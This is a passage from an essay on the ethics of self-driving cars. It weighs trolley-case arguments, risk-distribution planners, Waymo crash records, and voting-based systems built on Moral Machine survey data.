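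Always braking in a straight line also determines who gets hit, namely whoever is in the way. Many people may find that acceptable, since not intervening was the most popular impartial rule in the study by Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman. But the rule covers only emergencies. Krügel and Uhl (2022) point out in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that cars also distribute risk in ordinary traffic, where "hitting the brakes" is not a solution.

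### Emergencies in which braking is not enough

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argues that even a perfect car will sometimes crash, because it shares the road with people and animals whose movements it cannot fully predict. A car waiting at a red light with vehicles on every side cannot escape a distracted truck driver approaching from behind. Goodall's original version of the bus on the bridge also gives the car three options, not two:

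- It can drive off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself.
- It can hit the bus head-on, which causes a moderate crash involving both vehicles.
- It can try to squeeze past on the right. This avoids a crash if the bus returns to its lane, but the bus probably won't, and the result would then be a severe crash involving both vehicles.

Goodall also says that at highway speeds, braking and swerving is often more effective than braking alone. At 70 mph, a car can steer around an obstacle in less than a third of the distance it needs to stop, which is a great advantage if the next lane is empty. Davnall's dilemma assumes that the car will hit something in that lane too, so the two claims conflict less than they seem to.

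Lin adds that hard braking can be dangerous on a wet road or with another vehicle close behind. If rain halves the grip, the stopping distance from 40 mph doubles to about 41 metres, while the distance needed to steer around a pedestrian rises only from 11 to 16 metres. Animals create similar problems, and Lin cites estimates that deer cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States. It may be safer to drive over a squirrel than to swerve, but a deer can seriously injure the people in the car. *How self-driving cars can crash ethically* (World Economic Forum, 2016) describes a couch falling off a truck onto a busy freeway. The self-driving car has a large truck right behind it, a sturdy SUV on its left and a more fragile sedan on its right.

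None of these emergencies is a trolley case by Keeling's definition, because the car can't be certain of the outcomes. The critics are right that no car will meet a trolley case exactly as philosophers define it. But a car may well have to choose whom to endanger, and the uncertainty raises further moral questions. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* criticizes both supporters and opponents of trolley cases, yet it also treats crashes with unavoidable harm as certain to happen.

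### Does it matter if the cases never happen?

Keeling grants, for the sake of argument, that cars will never face such dilemmas, but denies that this makes trolley cases irrelevant. To conclude that they are irrelevant, one must also assume that a case matters only if cars will actually encounter it. Keeling uses a comparison with the ideal gas law to argue that this assumption is false. If the difference between killing someone and letting them die matters in a simple case, it presumably matters in a messy one too, unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

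One weakness of the comparison is that nobody can measure how far a moral principle departs from the truth in a real crash, whereas physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law. Keeling's reply gives designers a reason to consider the difference between killing and letting die, but it doesn't establish how much weight they should give it. Paulo (2023) goes further in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, defending direct analogies between the classic bystander and footbridge cases and some dilemmas for cars.

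Awad and colleagues agree that their scenarios are extremely improbable. The car has to be going too fast near a crossing, with failed brakes and no other way to stop, while the pedestrians stand still. But they reply that designers of any product need to plan for rare events with serious consequences. The few self-driving car crashes up to then had received far more press coverage than ordinary crashes, and a single real trolley case could badly damage public trust. Their argument is a good reason to prepare for rare crashes, but it doesn't make trolley cases especially important, since the earlier crashes attracted attention without being dilemmas.

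Awad and colleagues' other defense is what they call the statistical trolley problem. A car driving between a truck and a cyclist has to decide how much room to leave on each side, and over millions of miles such decisions affect who dies. Suppose that ordinary cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program for self-driving cars would kill 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, while another would kill 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Both reduce deaths from 100 to 20, but they divide the remaining deaths differently. This problem arises in ordinary driving, so it avoids the objection about realism. However, Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine's data do not solve it and are only a starting point for studying it.

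### Could a car that learns to drive apply the answer?

Even if philosophers agreed on what a car should do in every trolley case, engineers might be unable to use the answer. Himmelreich observes that trolley cases suit a "top-down" design, in which the car follows explicit rules. Engineers often use a "bottom-up" design instead, training a neural network on examples. Such a network may contain no rule that anyone could find or replace.

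Keeling considers this objection decisive against one use of trolley cases, which is to design algorithms that tell a car what to do in a crash. The philosopher Derek Leben, for example, has proposed an algorithm that compares everyone's chances of survival under each option and chooses the option in which the lowest of those chances is highest. Keeling thinks that cars can't follow such algorithms, because they won't know the chances precisely and because their software doesn't work by following explicit rules.

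But a moral theory can explain what makes an action right without being a procedure for choosing actions. Some utilitarians, for instance, think the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, but that people will produce more of it by cultivating virtues such as gratitude than by constantly calculating. Keeling argues that trolley cases can similarly help identify what matters in a crash, and that engineers and philosophers can then take it into account throughout the design process. This is a reasonable reply, but it leaves the hardest part to the engineers, who would still have to find a way to train the car to respect those considerations when ordinary driving provides very few examples of deadly emergencies.

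Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* raises a related objection. Brookings expects self-driving cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a mathematical model for making a series of decisions without knowing the exact state of the world. The car keeps estimating how likely different situations are and chooses actions that should give the best results over time. Brookings argues that this doesn't fit the trolley problem, which assumes that someone makes a single decision with full information. That is true, but the model needs numbers for how good or bad each result is. Someone has to decide how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than a parked car, so the model doesn't remove the need for moral judgements.

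### What the crash record can tell us

By 2026, driverless cars had driven far enough for their crashes to provide some evidence. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, reports about 271 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies that its cars were involved in only about three such crashes.

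The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organization, also found fewer crashes overall. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco.

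Some of the crashes resemble the emergencies that Goodall imagined in 2014. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report of a collision in Los Angeles in September 2026. An SUV travelling at high speed crossed an intersection onto the wrong side of the road. The Waymo car began to slow, but the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. The crash is similar to the bus on the bridge, but in the report Waymo doesn't say whether the car could have swerved or who would have been in danger if it had.

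Other crashes left the car with little or no choice. The Machine Record also documents a June 2026 crash in which an SUV rear-ended a Waymo car waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, much as in Goodall's example of the distracted truck driver. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* (2026) describes a crash in Phoenix that November. A speeding vehicle hit one stopped Waymo car and pushed it into another, and one person suffered life-threatening injuries. None of these accounts describes a car choosing between victims, but three crashes are far too few to rule out such choices elsewhere.

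More reports might not settle the matter, because companies write them for a different purpose. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes, including those that send someone to hospital. The Machine Record reproduces a typical example, a Waymo report about a crash in Atlanta in October 2026. The report describes how the vehicles moved and where they touched, but omits the exact date and location. It does not list the other manoeuvres the car evaluated or the results it predicted.

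A real trolley case could look like an ordinary accident. If a car braked and hit a pedestrian instead of swerving into a cyclist, the accident report might not mention the cyclist, who wasn't hit. If the car avoided everyone, there might be no report. Investigators would need the car's internal records to reconstruct its options, and even those might not help if a neural network had chosen the manoeuvre without comparing alternatives in a form people can read.

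Waymo's 271 million miles are also too few to detect very rare events. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case happened only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year, but the chance of finding even one in Waymo's miles would be only about 2%. Even if we knew that Waymo's cars had never faced one, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 90 million miles, or about 130,000 cases a year worldwide. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also note that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Those would not include Lin's cliff road, so the worldwide rate may differ from Waymo's.

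When a Waymo car can't determine what to do, it can stop and request help from a remote team. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that turned off traffic lights across a third of the city. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash, but some stopped in the road because the remote team couldn't keep up with their requests. Stopping for help works only when there is time to wait, and a trolley case would allow a second or two at most.

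The most prominent recent investigation of Waymo concerns cars that drove past stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin while the buses' red lights were flashing and their stop arms were out. The cars did not face a dilemma, because they could have stopped without sacrificing anyone. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, and its filing listed no collisions. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026) explains that most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had fully installed the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall had worked (The Machine Record, 2026; Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

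## Do the cases leave out risk and responsibility?

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, argue that trolley cases may be a poor guide to programming self-driving cars, even if the cars sometimes have to choose whom to endanger. In their example, a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. The five will die unless the car swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. Although this resembles the case of the tram heading for five workers, Nyholm and Smids think that programming the car differs from standing at the switch in who decides and when, in whether responsibility matters, and in how much anyone knows about the outcomes.

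### Many people deciding in advance

Like Lin, Nyholm and Smids stress that programmers decide long before a crash. They add that engineers, manufacturers, lawyers and ordinary citizens have to agree on how a car should respond, and can consider anything they think relevant, while the bystander at the switch considers only the few facts in the story. Nyholm and Smids suggest that deciding in advance might change which moral principle is appropriate. Minimizing the expected number of deaths may be a reasonable aim for people writing a policy, even if we wouldn't judge a panicking driver by it.

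This is a good objection to treating a verdict on one imagined crash as an instruction for a car, but it is less of a problem for Foot's use of the cases. She wanted to test a principle, and a committee can test its principles on a story about a tram without its members imagining themselves at the switch.

### Who is responsible?

Students who hear about the footbridge often ask whether the person who pushes the man would go to jail. Philosophy teachers usually tell them to set that question aside, according to Nyholm's *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023). After a real crash, people immediately ask about responsibility. When a Google car hit a bus in 2016, Google accepted part of the responsibility and promised to make its cars better at predicting what buses do. Later that year a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, hit a white truck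 that its sensors had not distinguished from the bright sky. Tesla denied responsibility but promised better sensors. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber offered her family a settlement and temporarily stopped testing there.

The philosopher Allen Wood, whom Nyholm and Smids quote, thinks that leaving out responsibility makes trolley cases useless for real ethics. Railways normally keep bystanders away from the switches, and the law would hold a meddling bystander responsible for any death. Wood thinks the real moral question is usually how anyone allowed the situation to arise. Faced with a similar puzzle about whom to rescue with a single lifeboat, the novelist Dorothy Allison asked why there weren't more lifeboats, a response Wood approves of. Nyholm and Smids think Wood goes too far, since unrealistic examples can be useful in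 theory, but they agree that nobody can ignore responsibility when putting cars on the road.

Responsibility may also affect who should bear the risk. In the standard trolley cases, everyone on the tracks is equally innocent. Nyholm reports that Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm both consider this an important difference from traffic, where one person's recklessness often creates the emergency. It can seem fair for the reckless person to bear more of the risk than someone who took every precaution.

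Keeling replies that this shows only that trolley cases aren't the whole answer. If the difference between killing and letting die matters, it doesn't stop mattering because fault matters too. He is right, and trolley cases can also include fault. Someone could put a trespasser on the side track, and the Moral Machine did include pedestrians crossing illegally. As Nyholm notes, Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White argue that Foot's and Thomson's early papers help distinguish people involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not. But we learn little from a choice between two groups of victims about the duties of those outside the scenario, such as the manufacturer that sold the car or the regulator that approved it.

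One of those duties might be to protect the car's passengers. In 2016 a Mercedes representative, Christoph von Hugo, said the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first. After a public outcry he said his remarks had been taken out of context. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that fairness rules out such a policy, because manufacturers must not systematically favor their passengers over people in other vehicles. Even if manufacturers owe their customers extra protection, it is hard to see why a cyclist who never bought the car should bear more risk to provide it.

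### Keeling's reply about risk

The outcomes in the truck example seem certain only because the story is so short. Nyholm and Smids point out that the car lacks information about how heavy the truck's load is, how slippery the road is, and whether the truck driver will brake in the last half-second. The passengers' chances depend on their health and their seat belts, and the pedestrian may jump clear. Many people would refuse to hit the pedestrian if that were certain to kill him, but might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save five others. Nyholm and Smids conclude that reasoning about risk is "categorically different" from reasoning about known facts.

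Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk, which has four elements:

- **Possible worlds** are the ways things might turn out to be. In one world the pedestrian jumps clear, and in another he doesn't.
- **Credences** are numbers from 0 to 1 for how confident the car is that each world is the actual one.
- **Outcomes** are the results of each action in each world.
- **Utilities** are numbers for how good or bad each outcome is morally.

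The best-known rule tells the car to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is

Σ *cr*(*ω*) × *u*(*x*)

Here *cr*(*ω*) is the credence in world *ω*, *u*(*x*) is the utility of the action's outcome in that world, and Σ sums over all the worlds. In a trolley case, one world has a credence of 1, so the sum is the utility of one outcome. Keeling argues that trolley cases help us work out what the utilities should reflect, such as harm, fairness or responsibility. We need to know this before we can weigh risks, because an expected utility is an average of utilities.

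To apply this to the truck example, suppose that letting one person die has a utility of −1 and that killing someone is *k* times as bad. If the car stays on course, it lets five passengers die, which scores −5. If it swerves, it kills the pedestrian with probability *p*, which scores −*kp*, so it should swerve when *kp* is less than 5. With *k* = 20, swerving is wrong if the pedestrian is certain to die (−20 against −5) but right if his risk is 10% (−2 against −5). Trolley cases could help us estimate *k*, since we could keep adding people to the main track until killing the one person seemed permissible.

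The model can explain why someone would reject a certain killing but accept a small risk of one. However, it assumes that a 10% risk of killing a person is exactly a tenth as bad as killing them, which is itself a moral claim. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, whom Nyholm and Smids quote, complains that moral theory mostly leaves out risk-taking by assuming that people know what their actions will cause. His complaint predates Keeling's paper, but it suggests a reply. If moral theory has to explain when we may expose people to risk, we can't settle the ethics first and add the probabilities later.

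This reply is strongest against anyone who thinks that killing an innocent person is always wrong, however many lives it would save. No finite value of *k* can represent that view. If *k* were infinite, even a one-in-a-billion risk of killing someone would outweigh every benefit of a journey, and nobody could justify driving. People who hold this view therefore need another principle for deciding which risks are acceptable, and cases whose outcomes are certain cannot provide it.

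### One person at 25%, or three at 10%

Risk also raises a question of fairness that is hard to see when outcomes are certain. Suppose a car must choose between option A, which exposes one person to a 25% risk of death, and option B, which exposes three other people to a 10% risk each. If the three risks are independent, the options compare as follows.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1 | 3 |
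| Expected deaths | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 25% | 27.1% |
| Chance that two or more people die | 0% | 2.8% |
| Highest risk to any one person | 25% | 10% |

A rule that minimizes expected deaths selects A, while a rule that minimizes the highest individual risk selects B. Giving additional deaths more or less weight doesn't remove the conflict. B is more likely to kill at least one person, and only B can kill two or three, so A is better on any scale that depends only on the number of deaths and treats more as worse. Someone who prefers B must care about how the options distribute risk among people before anyone knows who will be hurt.

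If every death is certain and the car must kill either one person or three, minimizing expected deaths still means killing one. But the highest individual risk is 100% either way, so minimizing that risk allows either choice, and the two rules no longer conflict. A rule under which one death and three are equally acceptable can't be the whole of morality. A trolley case is a good way to show that, but it can't show how many extra expected deaths, if any, we should accept to spare one person a very high risk.

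Keeling's model can account for this concern, because he defines outcomes broadly enough to include facts about what the agent did. The outcome of option A could include the fact that the car singled out one person for a 25% risk, with a negative utility attached to that fact. The model would then recommend B if the penalty were large enough. But we would have to judge cases involving risk to decide how large the penalty should be. Keeling shows that trolley cases remain relevant when outcomes are uncertain, but not that we can learn from them everything that belongs in the utilities.

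### Small risks across a fleet

*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) proposes the statistical trolley problem, which brings trolley cases closer to ordinary driving by considering many journeys at once.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's cars pass between a truck and a cyclist a billion times a year. If a car keeps to the middle of the gap, each pass has a 10-in-a-billion chance of killing the passenger in a collision with the truck, and the same chance of killing the cyclist. The company should expect about 10 passenger deaths and 10 cyclist deaths a year. If it moves the cars slightly towards the cyclists, the expected deaths might become 6 passengers and 16 cyclists. The shift would hardly be noticeable on any one journey, but over a year it would save four passengers and kill six more cyclists.

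This partly answers the objection about certainty. The programmers don't know who will die, but they can predict roughly how many people in each group will. However, the totals can hide how the risk is distributed. If a fleet faced options A and B a thousand times with different people each time, always choosing A would kill about 250 of the 1,000 people it endangered, and always choosing B would kill about 300 of 3,000. The totals favor A, but they leave out the reason for preferring B, which is that each person endangered has about a 10% chance of dying rather than 25%.

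Programmers decide in advance, which might favor A. If everyone were equally likely to end up in any of the four positions, A would give each person an average risk of 6.25% and B would give them 7.5%, so everyone would have a reason to agree to A beforehand. But people don't spend equal time as cyclists and passengers. Someone who cycles every day and never rides in a self-driving car would bear the risk of a policy that protects passengers without getting the benefit.

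Some safety researchers therefore reject the total as the only standard. Koopman and Widen argue that cars must achieve a favorable overall balance of risk without shifting risk onto vulnerable people. United Nations and European Union rules define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). That standard fits ordinary driving better than a trolley case does, but someone still has to decide which risks are unreasonable.

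### A car that shares out risk

Some engineers have built such decisions into the software that plans a car's path. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that repeats four steps as the car drives:

1. It generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths by whether they are acceptable, partly by checking them against a maximum risk.
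3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best available category.
4. It follows the path with the lowest cost, then starts again.

The maximum risk applies even when no crash is imminent. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. The planner compares acceptable paths by travel time and comfort as well as risk, but if no acceptable path is available, it compares paths by risk alone.

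Geisslinger and colleagues define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause, on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go. The harm depends mainly on how much a collision would change each party's speed, and the lighter party's speed changes more. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 30 mph hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the formula gives a change of about 28 mph for the cyclist and 2 mph for the car. The researchers used US crash data to relate these changes to the chance of serious injury, and deliberately left out age and gender.

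The cost of the risk on a path is

*J* = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

Somebody has to choose each weight *w*. *J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk to all road users, and *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. *J*<sub>M</sub> depends on the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *J*<sub>R</sub> gives less weight to people who are responsible for the danger, for example because they broke a traffic rule.

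Options A and B show the effect of the weights. Suppose the four people at risk are the only road users, a death counts as a harm of 1, and nobody is at fault.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.0625 | 0.075 |
| Average difference in risk | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Worst possible harm | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the planner chooses B, because B spreads the risks more evenly. It would choose A only if average risk had more than six times the weight of equality. The worst-harm term makes no difference, since someone could die either way. Geisslinger and colleagues call this term "maximin" and say it gives priority to the worst-off, but it ignores how likely each person is to be harmed, so it doesn't protect the person facing a 25% risk.

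Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They compared it with a "selfish" planner that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard planner that ignored risk. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most risks were close to zero. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish one, but it exposed other road users to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The harm in the simulated crashes mostly fitted this pattern, except that road users outside the car suffered similar harm overall under the ethical and selfish planners. They attributed this mismatch to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

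Geisslinger and colleagues didn't test the responsibility term, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. This term may be the hardest to get right. As they acknowledge, a pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker, and the car can't tell which. As printed, the formula averages risk over all road users in *J*<sub>B</sub> but adds up the reductions for responsibility in *J*<sub>R</sub>. Taken literally, with four road users, these two terms would reward the car for endangering anyone who was more than 25% responsible. That is presumably a slip, since the paper says that the planner never tries to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

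Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that Geisslinger's planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have detected that it has enough room, while the other driver does not know what it will do. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. This criticism seems unfair, because the planner's harm formula does account for those differences.

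Their own planner can minimize the risk to the car, the risk to others as they would estimate it, or the average of the two. In 683 simulated scenarios, using the average instead of the car's own risk raised the car's risk by about 7% to 9% and lowered every other road user's risk by 8% to 22%. Minimizing only the risk to others gave the worst overall result because it put the car in so much danger. The other vehicles did not respond to the car in these simulations either, and the researchers had to set other drivers' uncertainty about the car's actions by hand.

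Both planners show that engineers can write software that distributes risk without having it choose whom to kill. But neither removes the moral question. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum risk for society to decide, and a small change in a weight can change which people the car endangers.

### What people choose when nothing is certain

Psychologists can study how people distribute risk without making them choose a victim. Krügel and Uhl showed German participants a self-driving car between two road users and let the participants move the car left or right in 99 small steps. Participants learned that a collision was very unlikely, that moving the car closer to one side made a collision there more likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position gave the lowest total chance of a collision.

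When each of the other cars had one passenger, participants left the self-driving car almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they moved it closer to the car with fewer passengers. This raised the overall chance of a collision but lowered the chance of hitting the fuller car. Each one-point increase in the ratio of passengers, such as from 2:1 to 3:1, moved the car only about two steps. When a cyclist replaced one of the other cars, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, although a collision would have been just as deadly for everyone.

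Participants made very similar choices when they imagined themselves inside the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle increased their own risk. A follow-up experiment suggests they understood this. When asked where a collision was least likely for them, 51 participants chose positions that averaged out to the middle, and 50 of another 57 identified the correct picture.

Krügel and Uhl contrast this with the earlier surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers but preferred to buy cars that would protect them. They suggest that people are more generous when they face a small risk than when they face certain death. That seems plausible, since someone might enter a burning building to save a child if they had a good chance of getting out. But Krügel and Uhl asked where the car should drive, not which car people would buy,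 and they did not include a version with certain death for comparison.

The sample is also less representative than it appears. Of the 4,104 people who started the survey, only 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly and took part. The results therefore describe people who could follow a fairly demanding explanation of risk. They are useful for studying careful judgement, but not for measuring what the whole country thinks.

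*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Preferences were very similar across cultures, and in every country the vast majority of participants did not simply minimize the chance of an accident. This challenges the idea that a car only has to avoid collisions, because many people also care about who would be in the collision and will accept a slightly higher chance of a crash to make the worst one less likely.

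### Where the dispute stands

Nyholm has become more favorable to trolley cases since 2016, when he and Smids concluded that the literature on them was perhaps not even "a particularly good" place to look for guidance. By 2023 he thought that comparing car crashes with trolley cases was bound to be useful, at least indirectly, because working out the differences helps identify what matters in real crashes. He recommends combining the comparison with other methods, such as legal reasoning, and thinks researchers can divide the work. This is sensible advice, but indirect usefulness is a low standard, since even a bad analogy can teach us something once we see why it is bad.

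Trolley cases are directly useful only if people's verdicts on them can reveal what matters morally. Keeling assumes they can in his reply about risk. Yet philosophers have spent more than fifty years looking for a principle that explains the verdicts, and they still disagree. Thomson changed her own mind about the bystander. Some verdicts also seem to depend on details that are hard to defend. The psychologist Joshua Greene found that most people accept using a switch to drop the heavy man through a trapdoor onto the track, although people typically reject pushing him. Either way, he dies as a means of saving the five. If a verdict can depend on whether someone uses their hands or a switch, engineers have little reason to build it into a car's utilities.

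## Should public preferences decide how machines act?

Philosophers have not agreed on a principle that engineers could build into a car, so some researchers have proposed letting the public decide. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues took this idea most literally in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). They used the Moral Machine's data to build a system that estimates how each visitor would vote on a new dilemma and then chooses on behalf of them all. They intended it only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do.

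### From survey answers to a simulated vote

The system works in four steps:

1. **Collect choices.** The researchers used about 18.3 million Moral Machine answers from 1.3 million visitors, or roughly 14 each.
2. **Model each voter.** The system describes every option by 23 features, such as how many girls, doctors or dogs are in a group and whether the group is crossing legally. It estimates how much weight a voter gives each feature, and an option's score is the weighted sum of its features.
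3. **Average the weights** over all voters.
4. **Choose the option with the highest score** when a dilemma arises, using the average weights.

The first three steps happen in advance, because a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.

Suppose there are three voters, and only the numbers of adults and children saved matter. A car can save either two adults or one child.

| Voter | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Score for two adults | Score for one child | Preferred option |
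|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Adults |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Adults |
| Chloe | 3 | 11 | 6 | 11 | Child |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | Child |

The system saves the child, although two of the three voters would save the adults. Chloe's preference decides the outcome because her weights are larger, which in this model means that she answers more consistently. The probability that a voter chooses one option over another is Φ(*d*), where *d* is the difference between the two scores and Φ(*d*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*. Ana and Ben each have a difference of 1, so each would save the adults about 84% of the time. Chloe's difference is 5, so she would practically always save the child. If the three voted directly, the adults would get about 56% of the vote on average.

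Such reversals seem to be rare in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues tested 3,000 dilemmas and compared the averaged model's choices with the results of simulated votes by the individual models. The winner was the same 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. They also proved that designers don't have to choose between the common voting rules once the weights have been averaged, because the highest-scoring option would be a winner under all of them.

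These results show that averaging loses little information, but not that the individual models are accurate. Fourteen answers per voter are very few for estimating 23 weights. In a simpler simulation with ten features, the system picked the right winner 84% of the time after 30 answers per voter and 92% after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and point to later work that made better predictions by assuming that voters somewhat resemble one another.

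### Prejudiced majorities and outvoted minorities

A car that follows the voters' weights will also reproduce their prejudices. Moral Machine visitors favored executives over homeless people, and the system would learn this preference. Its designers hope that combining many people's views will cancel out individual moral mistakes. That may work for mistakes that differ from person to person, but it can't remove a bias that most people share.

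Noothigattu and colleagues themselves ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives. They could delete those features, but that would overrule the voters on moral grounds, and the vote was meant to avoid having to settle such questions first.

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied how averaging affects minorities. They imagined a population of two groups, with identical weights within each group. They gave every voter's weights the same overall size, so nobody could dominate as Chloe did, and looked only at the dilemmas on which the groups disagreed.

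Feffer and colleagues show that a minority of 30% gets its way in fewer than 30% of the dilemmas on which it disagrees with the majority, even if everyone answers honestly. In their model, this share falls as the groups disagree more, from about 26% when they disagree on half of all dilemmas to about 13% when they disagree on five out of six.

The minority does even worse if people answer strategically. It could exaggerate its preferences to pull the average towards its view, but the majority could exaggerate in the opposite direction. Because the majority is larger, it can always bring the average back to exactly what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever there is a stable outcome, in which neither group could do better by changing its answers, the majority wins every disputed case. Both examples above have a stable outcome, so the minority's share would fall from 26% or 13%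 to zero. There is no stable outcome if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed.

Visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to exaggerate, though they might have if their answers had controlled real cars. But the proof also assumes that voters know the groups' sizes and the average, which real voters would know only roughly, so losing every case is a worst case. The smaller-than-proportional share is a more realistic concern because it arises even when nobody votes strategically.

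Other ways of combining preferences also have problems. Using the median weight for each feature would let the majority win every disputed case, even if everyone reported their preferences honestly. Picking one person at random and following that person's preferences would give the minority a proportional chance of deciding and give nobody a reason to lie, but it would leave a major decision to luck. Feffer and colleagues conclude that no voting scheme can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and that people also need ways to discuss them.

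It also isn't obvious that a minority should win its share of decisions. If cyclists want cars to leave them more room and lose every vote, that seems unfair, because they bear the risk. But it seems fine for a minority that wants cars to spare men before women to lose every time. To distinguish these cases, we need a view about which preferences deserve to count, and we can't get that from a vote or from the percentage of cases each group wins.

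### A moral question or a political one?

The main reply to these objections is the Moral Machine team's argument that a rule is useless if the public rejects it. Himmelreich uses a similar concern to object to trolley cases. People disagree about moral principles, so society needs a compromise that most of them can accept, but trolley cases are about what one individual should do.

Keeling calls this the Wrong Question Argument. He agrees that rules for cars need broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough. If the public supported an immoral rule, its immorality would still be a reason to reject it. And if killing is worse than letting die, engineers have a reason to consider the difference even if the public doesn't care about it, although other reasons might outweigh that reason. Keeling also doubts that moral arguments must make a policy lose public support. The case for laws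 against theft and murder rests partly on morality, and most people accept those laws.

Keeling's reply works well against the idea that preferences alone should determine the answer, but less well against Himmelreich, who asked for "a kind of compromise". Such a compromise could come from a parliamentary debate as well as from adding up preferences. People who disagree about killing and letting die will probably also disagree about which public preferences are immoral. Somebody has to have the authority to settle the matter, and moral argument can't determine who that should be, although it can help them decide what to consider.

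Noothigattu and colleagues' view is closer to Keeling's than their system suggests. They hope to add ethical and legal principles over time, so that the vote would decide only what the principles leave open. They describe a kidney-exchange project that already uses preferences in this limited way. In that project, Freedman and colleagues asked 289 people to compare eight types of patient, but used the answers only to choose between plans that matched as many patients as possible.

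Voting also seems more reasonable when the voters know the work and have a stake in the result. Some of Noothigattu's team helped apply the same approach at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organizations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

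### Preferences, theories and human rights

In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair write that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill", but they don't think the majority is automatically right. Hölzer reviews the book from an engineer's point of view in *Enter Technico* (2025). Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the review as a doctoral student.

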